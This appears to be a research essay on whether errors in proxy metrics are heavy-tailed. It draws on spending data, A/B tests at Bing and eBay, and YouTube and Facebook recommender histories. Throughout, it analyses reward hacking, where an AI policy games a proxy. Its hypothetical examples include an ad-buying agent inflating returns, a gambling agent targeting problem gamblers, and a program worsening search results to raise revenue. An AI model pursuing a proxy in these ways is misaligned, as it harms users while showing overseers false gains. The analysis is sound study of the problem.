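ShareChat's figures show how concentrated spending is but don't include a tail index. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016) estimated one for eBay in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, using 174 groups of users in A/B tests, each of 1 to 30 million people. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000 a week, and they accounted for 20% of all spending. Among 100,000 users above that threshold, the tail index was about 2, with a plausible range of roughly 1.7 to 2.4. In two thirds of the groups, the fitted tail was heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

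With a tail index of 2, users who spend more than $2,000 spend $4,000 on average. The average across all users is then about $10, so the fitted tail starts at 200 times the average. When Taddy and colleagues drew samples of 50,000 users, the usual standard error was about a third of the actual error. In two of the four A/B tests they present, modelling the tail properly changed whether the result looked significant.

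They also believe that small changes to eBay's website hardly affect whether someone makes a big purchase, and they use this to justify assuming that different groups have similar tails. If they are right, big purchases are luck, and a system trained to adjust the website cannot learn to produce them. The belief is less plausible for an assistant that talks to customers and can recommend the most expensive item in the shop.

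Designers who want loyal customers might instead reward lifetime value, the total a customer spends before leaving for good. Its tail must be at least as heavy as the tail of single purchases, since anyone who makes one purchase above x also has a total above x. Spending also tends to look more concentrated over longer periods, since an occasional customer can look the same as a regular one over a single month. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) cites a study of a Canadian online casino where the top 20% of players supplied about 80% of revenue in any one month and 91.8% over a year.

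*Pareto law of the expenditure of a person in convenience stores* (Mizuno, Toriyama and colleagues, 2007) analyzes about 100 million receipts from a Japanese chain. The tail index was 2 for single shopping trips and 3, a lighter tail, for each customer's total over three months. A total cannot have a lighter tail than the purchases it contains, so the two figures must describe different groups of customers. The three-month totals cover only customers who paid with a prepaid card, about 5% of receipts, and the largest orders were probably paid for in other ways.

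Below 20,000 yen, the three-month totals followed a lognormal distribution. Over the range that matters, the power law above that has a lighter tail than the fitted lognormal would have if it continued upward. About one customer in 17,500 spends more than 200,000 yen under the power law, compared with about one in 600 under the lognormal. *Consumer Expenditure Distribution in India, 1983-2007* (2009) also uses a lognormal with a Pareto tail, for household spending.

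### Films and returns on investment

Films are convenient to study because distributors report the takings of each release. In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, De Vany and Walls (1999) examined 2,015 films in North America and concluded that revenue has a Pareto tail with infinite variance, which requires a tail index of 2 or less. They modeled revenue with Lévy stable distributions, all of which have infinite variance except the normal, so their fit could not have produced an index of 2.5 or 3 even if that were the true value.

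In *Demand stochastics, supply adaptation, and the distribution of film earnings*, Walls (2005) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Among the 206 films that earned over $45 million, the logarithm of revenue fell by 0.401 for each unit of the logarithm of rank. The inverse of that slope gives a tail index of about 2.5, which would make the variance finite. But the plot of log revenue against log rank bends downward even among these hits, and Walls found that a Weibull distribution fits better. Its tail is e^(−(x/s)^θ), where s sets the scale. He estimated θ at 0.75 for all films and 0.89 for the hits. Any θ below 1 makes the tail heavy, but 0.89 is not far from 1, where the tail is exponential. Under the power law, about one hit in 310 would earn more than $450 million, compared with about one in 13,000 under the Weibull fitted to the hits.

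A lognormal also fits films at least as well as a power law. *The statistical laws of popularity* (2010) rejected power-law tails for India and Japan, and also favored the lognormal for the United States because that distribution described more of the data. These distributions are all heavy-tailed, but the penalty β needed to stop a policy from optimizing for a rare reward differs greatly between them. It grows much more slowly under a Weibull with θ = 0.89 than under a Pareto.

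Returns on investment have a heavier tail than revenue. *A simple view of the heavy-tailed sales distributions* (2014) found tail indices of 1.04 and 1.12 for films' returns, just above 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. Dividing revenue by budget may be part of the reason. If budgets are spread evenly between 0 and £1 million and every film earns £1 million, then the return exceeds x with probability 1/x, for any x above 1. This is a Pareto tail with an index of 1, even though every film earns the same.

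The same thing can happen to an agent that buys advertisements and whose reward is the ratio of sales to advertising cost. Wei and colleagues say that businesses almost always care about such ratios. The agent could spend £1 showing an advertisement to someone who was about to buy a £500 machine anyway, and record a 500-fold return. Almost all of that return would be error, because the advertisement didn't cause the sale.

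Financial returns are another standard example of heavy tails. De Vany and Walls cite work that fits Lévy distributions to the returns of the S&P 500 and the New York Stock Exchange's composite index, and choosing that family again rules out a tail index between 2 and infinity. These distributions describe how the market moves from one period to the next. A trading program can turn a large move into a large expected reward only if it can predict the move, so the tail of expected reward across its possible trades may be much lighter.

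### When a large sale is error

One customer in the Japanese data bought 1,127 drinks and 2,254 sandwiches in a single visit. The bill was 559,590 yen, about 1,400 times the chain's average. She was presumably buying for a large group. If so, the sale was worth roughly as much to her and the group as its size suggests, although she had probably decided to buy before she arrived.

Film revenue has a different safeguard, which is that it adds up many small purchases. When a film earns $300 million, tens of millions of people have each spent a few dollars, so no single person's mistake matters much, though many people can still make the same mistake. *Blockbusters, Bombs and Sleepers* found a tail index of about 2 for both opening and total revenue, so the tail exists before audiences have had much time to tell each other whether a film is good. But the films in De Vany and Walls's data earned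 only about 35% of their revenue in the first week. They argue that word of mouth determines the rest, and that stars and marketing cannot override it.

Gambling has neither safeguard. A few people supply much of the revenue, and the operator earns exactly what its customers lose. Forrest and McHale studied a year of records from 139,152 British online accounts with seven operators. They ranked customers by how much they staked and measured revenue as stakes minus winnings.

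| Product | Revenue from top 1% | Top 5% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingo | 34% | 61% | 83% |
| Sports betting | 35% | 65% | 88% |
| Slots | 41% | 70% | 90% |
| Virtual casino | 60% | 82% | 94% |
| All gambling | 37% | 67% | 89% |

The bottom half of customers supplied 0.51% of the revenue. For comparison, Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers supplied 67% on average. In the British data, the top 5% supplied 67% of revenue and the top 1% supplied 37%. If the top of the British distribution is Pareto, these two shares imply a tail index of about 1.6. This figure is rough because the ranking uses stakes rather than losses.

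Luck can also raise or lower gambling revenue. *Differences in online gambling expenditure between players* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) includes data on 361,891 players in the United States, who on average bet €11,165 each in October 2025 and lost only about €6. Operators typically keep 1 to 10% of the money bet on casino games, which would have meant an average loss of at least €100. A few enormous wins explain the difference. The largest, €11.14 million, lowered the average loss by €31. Regulation can cap spending that otherwise has no upper limit. The top 20% of players placed 95% of the money bet in the United States but 79% in the Netherlands, where players face a monthly deposit limit of €700.

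More importantly, a disproportionate share of this revenue comes from people whom gambling harms. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviews the evidence. In a Finnish survey, problem gamblers were 2.8% of gamblers but accounted for 18.8% of spending. Among the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most, 29% were problem gamblers. A study of online casino accounts attributed over 70% of revenue to people with gambling problems.

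These shares don't by themselves make the revenue bad on balance. Suppose each pound from a customer without a problem does an amount of good a, each pound from a customer with a problem does an amount of harm b, and a share s of revenue comes from customers with a problem. Revenue does net harm if

b/a > (1 − s)/s.

With the Finnish share of 18.8%, revenue would do net harm only if a harmful pound did more than 4.3 times as much harm as an ordinary pound does good. With the online casinos' 70%, the threshold falls to 0.43 times. So casino revenue could easily be a proxy whose increases lower true value, while the Finnish total, which includes lotteries, is harder to judge.

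Large losses are also an imperfect sign of harm. Forrest and McHale note that customers in the top 10% typically exceed proposed limits for safer gambling, but only 7–12% of people who exceed those limits report harm. Wilbur, a researcher on a UC San Diego study, said in comments reposted by the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling that much of the spending comes from wealthier people, while lower-income people who gamble smaller amounts probably have the most problems. If so, much of the harm lies outside the tail of revenue, and inspecting the largest accounts would miss it.

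Some of the harm is clearly in the tail, though. *Gambling among indebted individuals*, which used bank records of people already in debt, found that the top 1% of gamblers lost an average of €172,668 each in a year. Harm may grow faster than losses, for example if the first thousand euros comes out of savings and a later thousand out of the rent money. If harm grows with the square of the loss, its tail index is half that of losses, because x² exceeds y whenever x exceeds √y. An index of 1.6 for losses would become 0.8 for harm, and the error would then have a much heavier tail than the revenue. The studies that Kesaite and colleagues review can't confirm this, because their findings differ on whether the risk of harm rises steadily with spending, levels off or accelerates, and because they measure the likelihood of harm rather than its size.

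When a system chooses which customers to approach, these tails across customers become tails across its actions. Suppose a gambling site's agent starts by sending bonus offers to customers at random, and each offer raises the recipient's losses by the same percentage. On the British figures, an offer to someone in the top 1% then brings in 37 times as much as the average offer. Sending this group 10% of the offers instead of 1% multiplies the gain per offer by 4.3, with a KL divergence of only 0.14 nats from random selection. If the Finnish proportion applied, about three in ten of the redirected offers would go to problem gamblers. A catering wholesaler's agent could also learn to favour its largest customers, but most of them would just get their orders sooner.

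## Metric gains across product changes, and how much of them is error

A/B tests are the best existing record of how a metric's expected value varies between actions. Researchers have estimated the distribution of product changes' effects at several companies, and the most detailed estimates come from Microsoft.

### Bing's experiments

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) uses data from 1,505 tests of changes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and keeps 1,466 after removing some with engineering and design problems. The average test covered about 20 million users and ran for 11 days. The main metric was the success rate, the share of a user's searches that found what the user wanted. Microsoft infers from the user's behavior whether a search succeeded.

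Most changes had almost no effect. The middle half of the measured effects spanned 0.036%, about what noise alone would produce given the average standard error of 0.029%. But the largest gain was 1.525%, at least 15 standard errors above zero, and that one test accounts for about 40% of the variance of all 1,466 results. Microsoft's staff value a 1% gain in success rate at hundreds of millions of dollars.

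To estimate the tail, Azevedo and colleagues treat each measured effect as a true effect plus noise. The noise is normal, because each result averages millions of users, and its size is known for every test. They assume the true effects follow a Student's t distribution with unknown centre, scale and degrees of freedom, the last of which equals the tail index α. They choose the values that make the measured effects most likely. Normal noise almost never produces a result 15 standard errors from zero, so under this model such results have to come from the true effects.

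For the success rate, α was 1.15, low enough that the variance is infinite. For three other short-run metrics, it was between 0.84 and 1.32. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses a curve with α = 1.31, a scale of 0.0030% and a centre just below zero. The next table shows how often large gains occur under that curve, under a normal distribution with the same scale, and under a wider normal that matches the variance of the data.

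| Gain above the average change | Student's t, α = 1.31 | Normal, same scale | Normal, matching the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1 in 59 | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 280 | 1 in 10^243 | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.3% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 10^2174 | 1 in 10^61 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the normal in the middle column is narrower than anyone would fit to these data. Even with the wider normal in the last column, Bing would almost never see a gain of 0.3%, whereas under the t it would see about one in a data set of this size. A few changes therefore produce most of the benefit. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the research in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

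Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, fitted the same kind of model to the revenue effects of eBay's 2016 tests. They estimated α at 2.31, which makes the variance finite, with a scale of 0.18%. With these values, about one change in 340 beats the average by more than ten times the scale. However, they restricted α to between 1.1 and 4, so they could not have found a light tail. They chose this range after plotting the measured effects, which had much heavier tails than a normal distribution. Some of that heaviness could come from mixing precise and imprecise tests, because the typical standard error was about 0.3 but a few were as large as 2.

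Azevedo and colleagues cite three papers as evidence of fat tails at Facebook, including *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (2017), but give no tail index. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted normal distributions to three groups of tests at Netflix. They write that the tail matters and should be estimated with care, but a normal distribution always has thin tails, so their fits don't show whether the tails at Netflix are heavy.

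### How far to trust the fit

A t distribution has a power-law tail whatever the data look like, so part of the result is an assumption. Its degrees of freedom also have to fit both the middle of the data and the extremes. If nine changes in ten were trivial and the rest came from a much wider normal distribution, the true tail would be light, but a fitted t would probably still have a low α. Azevedo and colleagues recognize this danger, so they restricted the data to similar kinds of change. They avoided the standard method that assumes no shape because its estimate is always a finite set of points, which can't have a fat tail.

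The largest gain may not have been real either. If the 2019 overview still refers to the success rate, the spread it reports is too small to include a gain of 1.525%, unless the number of tests had nearly doubled. Azevedo and colleagues had probably removed or corrected that result by then. The estimate of α rose only from 1.15 to 1.31, so the heavy tail doesn't seem to depend on one test.

The case for heavy tails doesn't depend much on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the gains Bing measured. Suppose a system proposes changes according to the curve, and training raises its average gain by 0.03%, ten times the curve's scale, by making gains above 1% more common. The curve puts the average of such gains at 4.2%, far beyond anything Bing measured, and the KL divergence would be 0.02 nats. If gains could not exceed 1.5%, the divergence would still be only about 0.1 nats, compared with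 50 nats for a normal distribution with the same scale. This metric is therefore heavy-tailed in the effective sense over the range Bing has measured.

The more serious limit is that engineers proposed these changes to improve a mature product. The study also excluded changes that affected only a small set of searches. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to other settings. A language model that writes replies has a different range of actions. Most are much smaller than a redesign of a search engine, and some may be stranger than anything an engineer would submit for testing.

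Headline tests are closer to what a language model does. Upworthy, an American news site, used to show readers different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published 32,487 of these tests as *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Using this archive, *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3%. So wording alone affects the click rate, and a model could learn to exploit that. But the effect is broad and moderate, and a click rate cannot rise above 100%. Extreme effects are also hard to detect in the archive because the measured click rates are noisy. If 3,500 readers see a headline and 50 click, the standard error is about 14% of the click rate, several times the effect of a negative word.

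### Lucky winners

A very large measured gain can also be a fluke, as one replication showed. A marketing paper had reported that changing a website's buttons from square to rounded raised the click rate by 55%. In 919 visits, the square version got 32 clicks and the rounded one got 53. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three large websites with over 7.1 million users in total.

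| Test | Participants | Measured gain from rounded buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 visits | 55% |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% |
| Obs-BYGG, a Norwegian hardware chain | 2.25 million users | 0.29% |
| Obs, a Norwegian hypermarket | 1.95 million users | 0.73% |

None of the three new results was statistically significant, and their combined estimate was a gain of 0.21%. If that is the true effect, significant results from a test as small as the original would overstate it by a factor of more than 200 on average. Any small test would have the same problem, because its standard error is so large that an accurate estimate never looks significant. The results that people notice and publish are therefore the exaggerated ones.

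Larger companies also end up with features that passed by luck, because they retest ones that failed. At eBay, teams often modified a failed feature and tested it again, and Goldberg and Johndrow found that 1% of features went through nine or more tests in a year. A feature that has no effect has about a 37% chance of passing at least one of nine tests at the usual 5% threshold.

The remedy is to judge each new result against the distribution of past effects, as *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) does for Amazon's supply-chain trials. How much to discount a result depends on that distribution's tail. The table gives the expected true gain for three results in a typical Bing test. The t column follows from thresholds that Azevedo and colleagues report in their overview, and the last column uses a normal distribution with the same variance.

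| Measured gain | In standard errors | Expected true gain, Student's t | Expected true gain, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.05% | 0.03% |

If true effects follow a normal distribution, every result shrinks by about 60%. If they follow the heavy-tailed t distribution, a result of 2.39 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant, shrinks by four fifths, but larger results keep most of their size. An enormous gain is therefore probably a real gain in the metric when true effects are heavy-tailed and the test is large. The 55% result for rounded buttons is consistent with this, because it was only about two standard errors in a test of 919 visits.

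A real gain in the metric can still be worthless, and repeating the test will not reveal that.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

The best-known example is a Bing test in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by these numbers the bug looked like a great success.

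People who didn't find an answer searched again, which added queries. The advertisements hadn't become worse, so they looked more relevant beside the poor results, and people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues expected neither gain to last, because customers would leave for a competitor. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

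queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Within a test, the number of users can't show which version is better, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Queries per session should usually fall, since a good search engine answers quickly, but they also fall when people give up. The bug had raised total queries by raising queries per session. The remaining factor, sessions per user, should rise when satisfied people come back, so Bing made it a key part of the measure it uses to judge tests.

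A 30% increase is huge in this setting. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues note that effects at Bing rarely exceed 0.3%, although revenue may move more easily than the metrics behind that figure. The bug was a single action with a very large U and a V below that of the old product, so X was even larger than the recorded gain. This fits the pattern of heavy-tailed error, in which most of the proxy gain comes from one extreme action. One case cannot establish a tail index, but it shows that errors of this size occur without anyone seeking them. A program rewarded for revenue per user could find the same trick by making its search results slightly worse, then worse still.

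The size of the gain alone would not have exposed the error. In the same paper, Kohavi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's real-estate site in which one of six designs for a "Find a home" box raised revenue by almost 10%. As far as anyone knows, that improvement was real. In a log of revenue gains, it would have ranked just below the bug, and only someone who looked at the search results could have told the two apart.

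Measurement faults are another source of error. In one Bing test, a piece of code made the site slightly slower when people clicked on a search result, yet recorded clicks went up. Azevedo and colleagues explain that a slower page can make clicks easier to detect, so the count rises even if people click no more than before. They removed tests with signs of such faults because a few false outliers could make a light-tailed distribution of true effects look heavy-tailed. That is right for their purpose, but a training algorithm receives the metric as recorded. A recording fault that raises the reward is part of X, and a policy can learn to trigger it. The cleaning may therefore have removed some of the errors that matter here from the data behind the published tail of 1.15.

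In some areas of Bing, human raters judge the results of a change before it goes to an A/B test, and about 20% of changes fail. Azevedo and colleagues suggest testing those changes too, since the raters' scores barely predict the test results, and 20% more tests would raise the total gain by about 18%. This would be good advice if the success rate were the goal. But raters' scores are most useful when they reflect harms that the metric doesn't measure, and in that case they should predict the metric poorly. For example, raters would almost certainly have rejected the search results that the bug produced.

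Leaving aside the costs of testing, Sudijono and colleagues recommend that Netflix try many more ideas and accept results with much weaker statistical evidence. This would further increase the pressure on the metric. They also warn that companies that optimize short-term metrics may harm users and face a backlash.

### Short-term gains against long-term outcomes

With enough A/B tests, a company could study the error more systematically by comparing each change's effect on a quick metric with its effect months later on something closer to the company's real goal. If the later outcome stands for V, the difference between the two effects, in common units, is an estimate of X for that change.

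Google has done part of this for advertising. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments that showed groups of users different advertisements for a long period and then showed all of them the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned. Users who had seen poor advertisements clicked less afterwards, an effect the paper calls ads blindness, and users who had seen good ones clicked more. Google later halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages. Showing more advertisements brings in money now but teaches people to ignore them later, so the error in short-term revenue as a measure of long-term revenue grows with the number shown. This error is systematic and expensive, but there is no sign that it is heavy-tailed.

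Azevedo and colleagues fitted the same model to two long-run measures of how much people use Bing and got tail indices of about 4 and 3.8, against 1.15 for the short-run success rate. Taken at face value, this is alarming. If long-run use stands for V and the success rate for the proxy U, then V has a much lighter tail than U, so the heavy tail must be in the error. The gap between the indices is also well over 1, and if errors are independent, a gap over 1 means that strict selection on the proxy brings V back to its base level.

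The long-run estimates can't support that conclusion, however, because they are nearly all noise. For the first long-run metric, the measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.158%, the same as their average standard error. For the second, the effects varied less than the average standard error. Suppose every 1% gain in success rate really raised long-run use by 0.2%. Once both were in the same units, the error would be zero and the two tails would have the same index. But even the largest gain in the data, 1.525%, would raise long-run use by only 0.3%, or about two standard errors, so the fit would look much as it does now. Azevedo and colleagues say that changes in these long-run metrics are extremely hard to detect. For this reason, Bing's engineers decide most launches by short-run metrics, though they consider the long-run ones more important.

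Other studies test whether the short-term metric leads to the right decision. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) summarizes a Netflix study of 200 A/B tests with 1,098 variants. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the outcome after 63 days in 95% of cases, and 79% of the launches they recommended were right. These figures are encouraging, though 63 days is a short time for subscribers to lose trust. They also count every disagreement equally, so agreement would be 95% whether the five wrong predictions in a hundred were each off by 0.01% or by 30%.

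Amudala proposes a score for short-term metrics that combines their correlation with the long-term outcome, how often the two move in the same direction, and how often the short-term metric points the wrong way within groups of users. In 80 simulated tests, decisions based on the best short-term metrics agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average. This figure means little, because a rule that launched everything would have done just as well. The long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50 tests that Amudala made by randomly splitting one large advertising trial, and in 29 of the 30 that used data from a video service. Because the same treatment recurs within each data set, these tests also cannot show how error varies from one action to another.

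The joint model in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* uses real tests, but it assumes normality, which rules out a heavy-tailed difference.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the tail of that difference. Large companies have the data, and noise obscures the extremes less than it obscures ordinary changes. One change in the Bing data lowered a long-run metric by 2.2%, which was at least 4.7 standard errors, and an error as large as the bug's would stand out far more clearly. A company with thousands of finished tests could therefore count its largest errors even if it cannot measure the typical ones.

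## What recommender systems exploited when they optimized engagement

A recommender system chooses which videos or posts to show each person. Large platforms have long tuned theirs to increase engagement, which includes clicks, minutes watched, comments and other recorded reactions. The failures of these systems are therefore indirect evidence about the error in such metrics. The error is more likely to be heavy-tailed if the gains in engagement came from a few extreme actions than if they came from a broad, moderate shift.

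Most of these systems predicted how a person would react to each item and put the highest predictions first, which is a form of best-of-n rather than reinforcement learning. The people who made videos and posts acted as a second optimizer, because they noticed what ranked highly and made more of it. A KL penalty can limit how far a recommender changes its choices among existing items, but it doesn't control what creators make next.

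| What counted | The exploit | How the company noticed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (YouTube, until 2012) | Creators used misleading titles and thumbnails | Viewers hopped from video to video | Ranked by watch time |
| Watch time (YouTube, from 2012) | Sensational videos reached homepages | Staff saw them there | Demoted them; also used surveys |
| Comments and reshares (Facebook, from 2018) | Publishers and parties posted divisive material | Complaints, user surveys, internal research | Gave reshare chains less weight on some topics |
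| Emoji reactions (Facebook, from 2017) | Posts that made people angry rose in the feed | Data scientists compared reactions with post quality | Stopped counting "angry" in 2020 |
| Short comments (Facebook) | People commented "." to lift a post | Not reported | Stopped counting single characters |
| Live video (Facebook) | Poor videos went viral very fast | Internal research | Cut the top multiplier from 600 to 60 |

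### Clicks and watch time on YouTube

Cristos Goodrow, who took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, describes what happened next in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). His team set a learning algorithm to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. But someone who searched for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try another video, and each disappointing video still counted as a view. Engineers recognized the problem when they saw people switching between videos instead of finishing them. By then some creators were earning a living from such videos, and one told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make them.

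If a search takes five clicks instead of one, a proxy that counts clicks rises fivefold even though the viewer is worse off. But one recommendation can't get more than one click, and few people will click fifty times before giving up, so large gains have to come from many small deceptions.

On March 15, 2012, YouTube began ranking by watch time, and views fell by about 20% in a day. The most popular creators kept their views, as did those whose videos people watched to the end. If a few enormous hits had produced the extra clicks, the losses should have been greatest among the most popular creators. This only suggests that the clicks came from elsewhere, because Goodrow gives no breakdown of the losses.

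It is less clear how much the switch raised total viewing. In a 2012 post, YouTube, which had the full data but also a stake in the result, reported that total viewing rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had fallen, although the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A fifth fewer views, each 17% longer, would mean about 7% less viewing. Business Insider reported that the average view rose from one minute to four over a year, which would have more than tripled the total. These averages can't all measure the same thing.

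Creators soon tried to exploit watch time as well. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would work, because it was now optimizing the length of the viewer's whole session.

Sensational content was harder to deal with. In a later account of its recommender, YouTube says that staff noticed tabloid-style videos on homepages in 2015 and demoted them. Watch time then rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving the videos alone. So a system built to raise watch time had been choosing videos that lowered it, probably because it could measure the immediate gain in viewing but not the later drop in visits. An effect of 0.5% looks like a mild error spread across many videos, though a small number of videos could have caused most of the loss.

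Some minutes are also worth less than others. YouTube gives the example of staying up late to watch random videos instead of learning a language. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged through surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The surveys ask people to rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Since few people answer, YouTube trains what is effectively a reward model to predict everyone else's ratings, and checks it against answers it has held back. The rating has a ceiling, but the number of minutes it is used to include or exclude has the same tail as before.

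Behaviour also influences predicted satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) says that survey answers are extremely sparse and that most methods still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline data. If a model infers satisfaction from long viewing, it can predict a high rating for a video that holds people's attention without pleasing them.

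Even perfect ratings from viewers wouldn't measure accuracy, because a viewer can be delighted by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore pays people to judge the quality of information, trains classifiers on their judgments, and since 2019 has demoted "borderline" videos. In the United States, this cut watch time of such videos from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70%. YouTube denies that borderline videos are unusually engaging, and points out that videos arguing for a flat Earth get far fewer views on average than those arguing for a round one. That average doesn't settle the matter, because views are heavy-tailed and a few exceptional videos could have most of them.

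### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

YouTube has also used reinforcement learning directly. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel et al., 2018) describes a policy that chooses among millions of videos. A recommendation is rewarded only if someone clicks it, and the reward is based on that person's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. The policy is one of many systems that suggest candidate videos, and a separate model selects the ones people see.

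The policy learns mostly from records of what earlier recommenders showed. A video that those recommenders rarely chose appears in few records, so each of its records has to count for more. The strength of the push from one record is

(new probability / old probability) · reward.

Suppose the old system showed a video 0.01% of the time and the new policy would show it 2% of the time. The ratio is 200, so if one viewer happened to stay on YouTube all evening after watching the video, training would count that evening 200 times. Chen and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at about 20.

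They tested their changes on live users, with these results:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Make some choices at random and learn from them | +0.07% | – |
| Correct for what older systems had shown | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Allow for showing many videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raise the cap on the ratio from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | – |

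*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these percentages can't be added, because each improved system became the control for the next test. The tests also didn't compare reinforcement learning with YouTube's whole recommender.

The last row matters most for heavy tails. Chen and colleagues suspect that with a looser cap, the policy could overfit to a few records that had high rewards by chance. If so, the problem was luck, as with the imaginary shop's order for 500 kettles. It wasn't an exploit, because an exploit of this reward would have raised viewing time, and viewing time fell.

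No test measured true value. When people watched more videos in the same amount of time, Chen and colleagues concluded that users were enjoying themselves more, although YouTube had stopped trusting view counts in 2012. When the next change led people to watch fewer videos, the researchers counted that as an improvement too. Both conclusions may be right, but the data can't confirm either.

They also tried a training method that penalizes KL divergence from the old recommenders, and it brought no further improvement. They argue that keeping a policy close to its predecessor doesn't suit recommendation, because the catalogue and people's tastes change so fast that the policy has to change a lot. If other platforms agree, few recommenders have a KL penalty, the safeguard whose failure the theorems describe. However, their policy did not narrow to a few popular items. After the correction for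 older systems, the share of nominations from outside the previous favourites nearly tripled.

### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. The company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", which it built in little more than a month. According to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the users were to each other, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

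To set these weights, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also analyzed experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and predicted how many more posts their authors would write. The weights therefore reflected two goals, meaningful interactions and more posting, and more posting was good for Facebook whether or not anyone enjoyed reading the posts.

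A comment earned points whether it was friendly or angry. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* gives the example of a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people who criticized BuzzFeed for publishing the list or argued with each other about race. If every comment was long enough to earn 30 points, the comments were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any reduction for strangers. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while news videos and articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience.

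Facebook's researchers found the same incentive elsewhere. A memo from November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed, in a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. (A security firm also found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have raised the number anyway.)

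These examples look like a broad shift. A party that makes four fifths of its posts negative has changed its everyday output, and the memo describes a tendency across many publishers. Extremes are more likely among reshares. Facebook gave a post extra credit if it expected people further down a chain of reshares to react, and the expected total for such a chain can be very large. In early tests, reducing this credit for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz give no figures on whether a few posts or many had benefited.

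The new ranking did well by Facebook's own measures. The fall in comments slowed, and more people used the site each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent declined, as Facebook had predicted, while Metz cites an internal note that it increased. But in surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had gone down, so the proxy and at least one measure of true value were moving in opposite directions.

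### The angry reaction

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that Facebook began giving an angry reaction five times the weight of a like in 2017, and that its data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. This is the best-known part of the story and the part critics dispute most.

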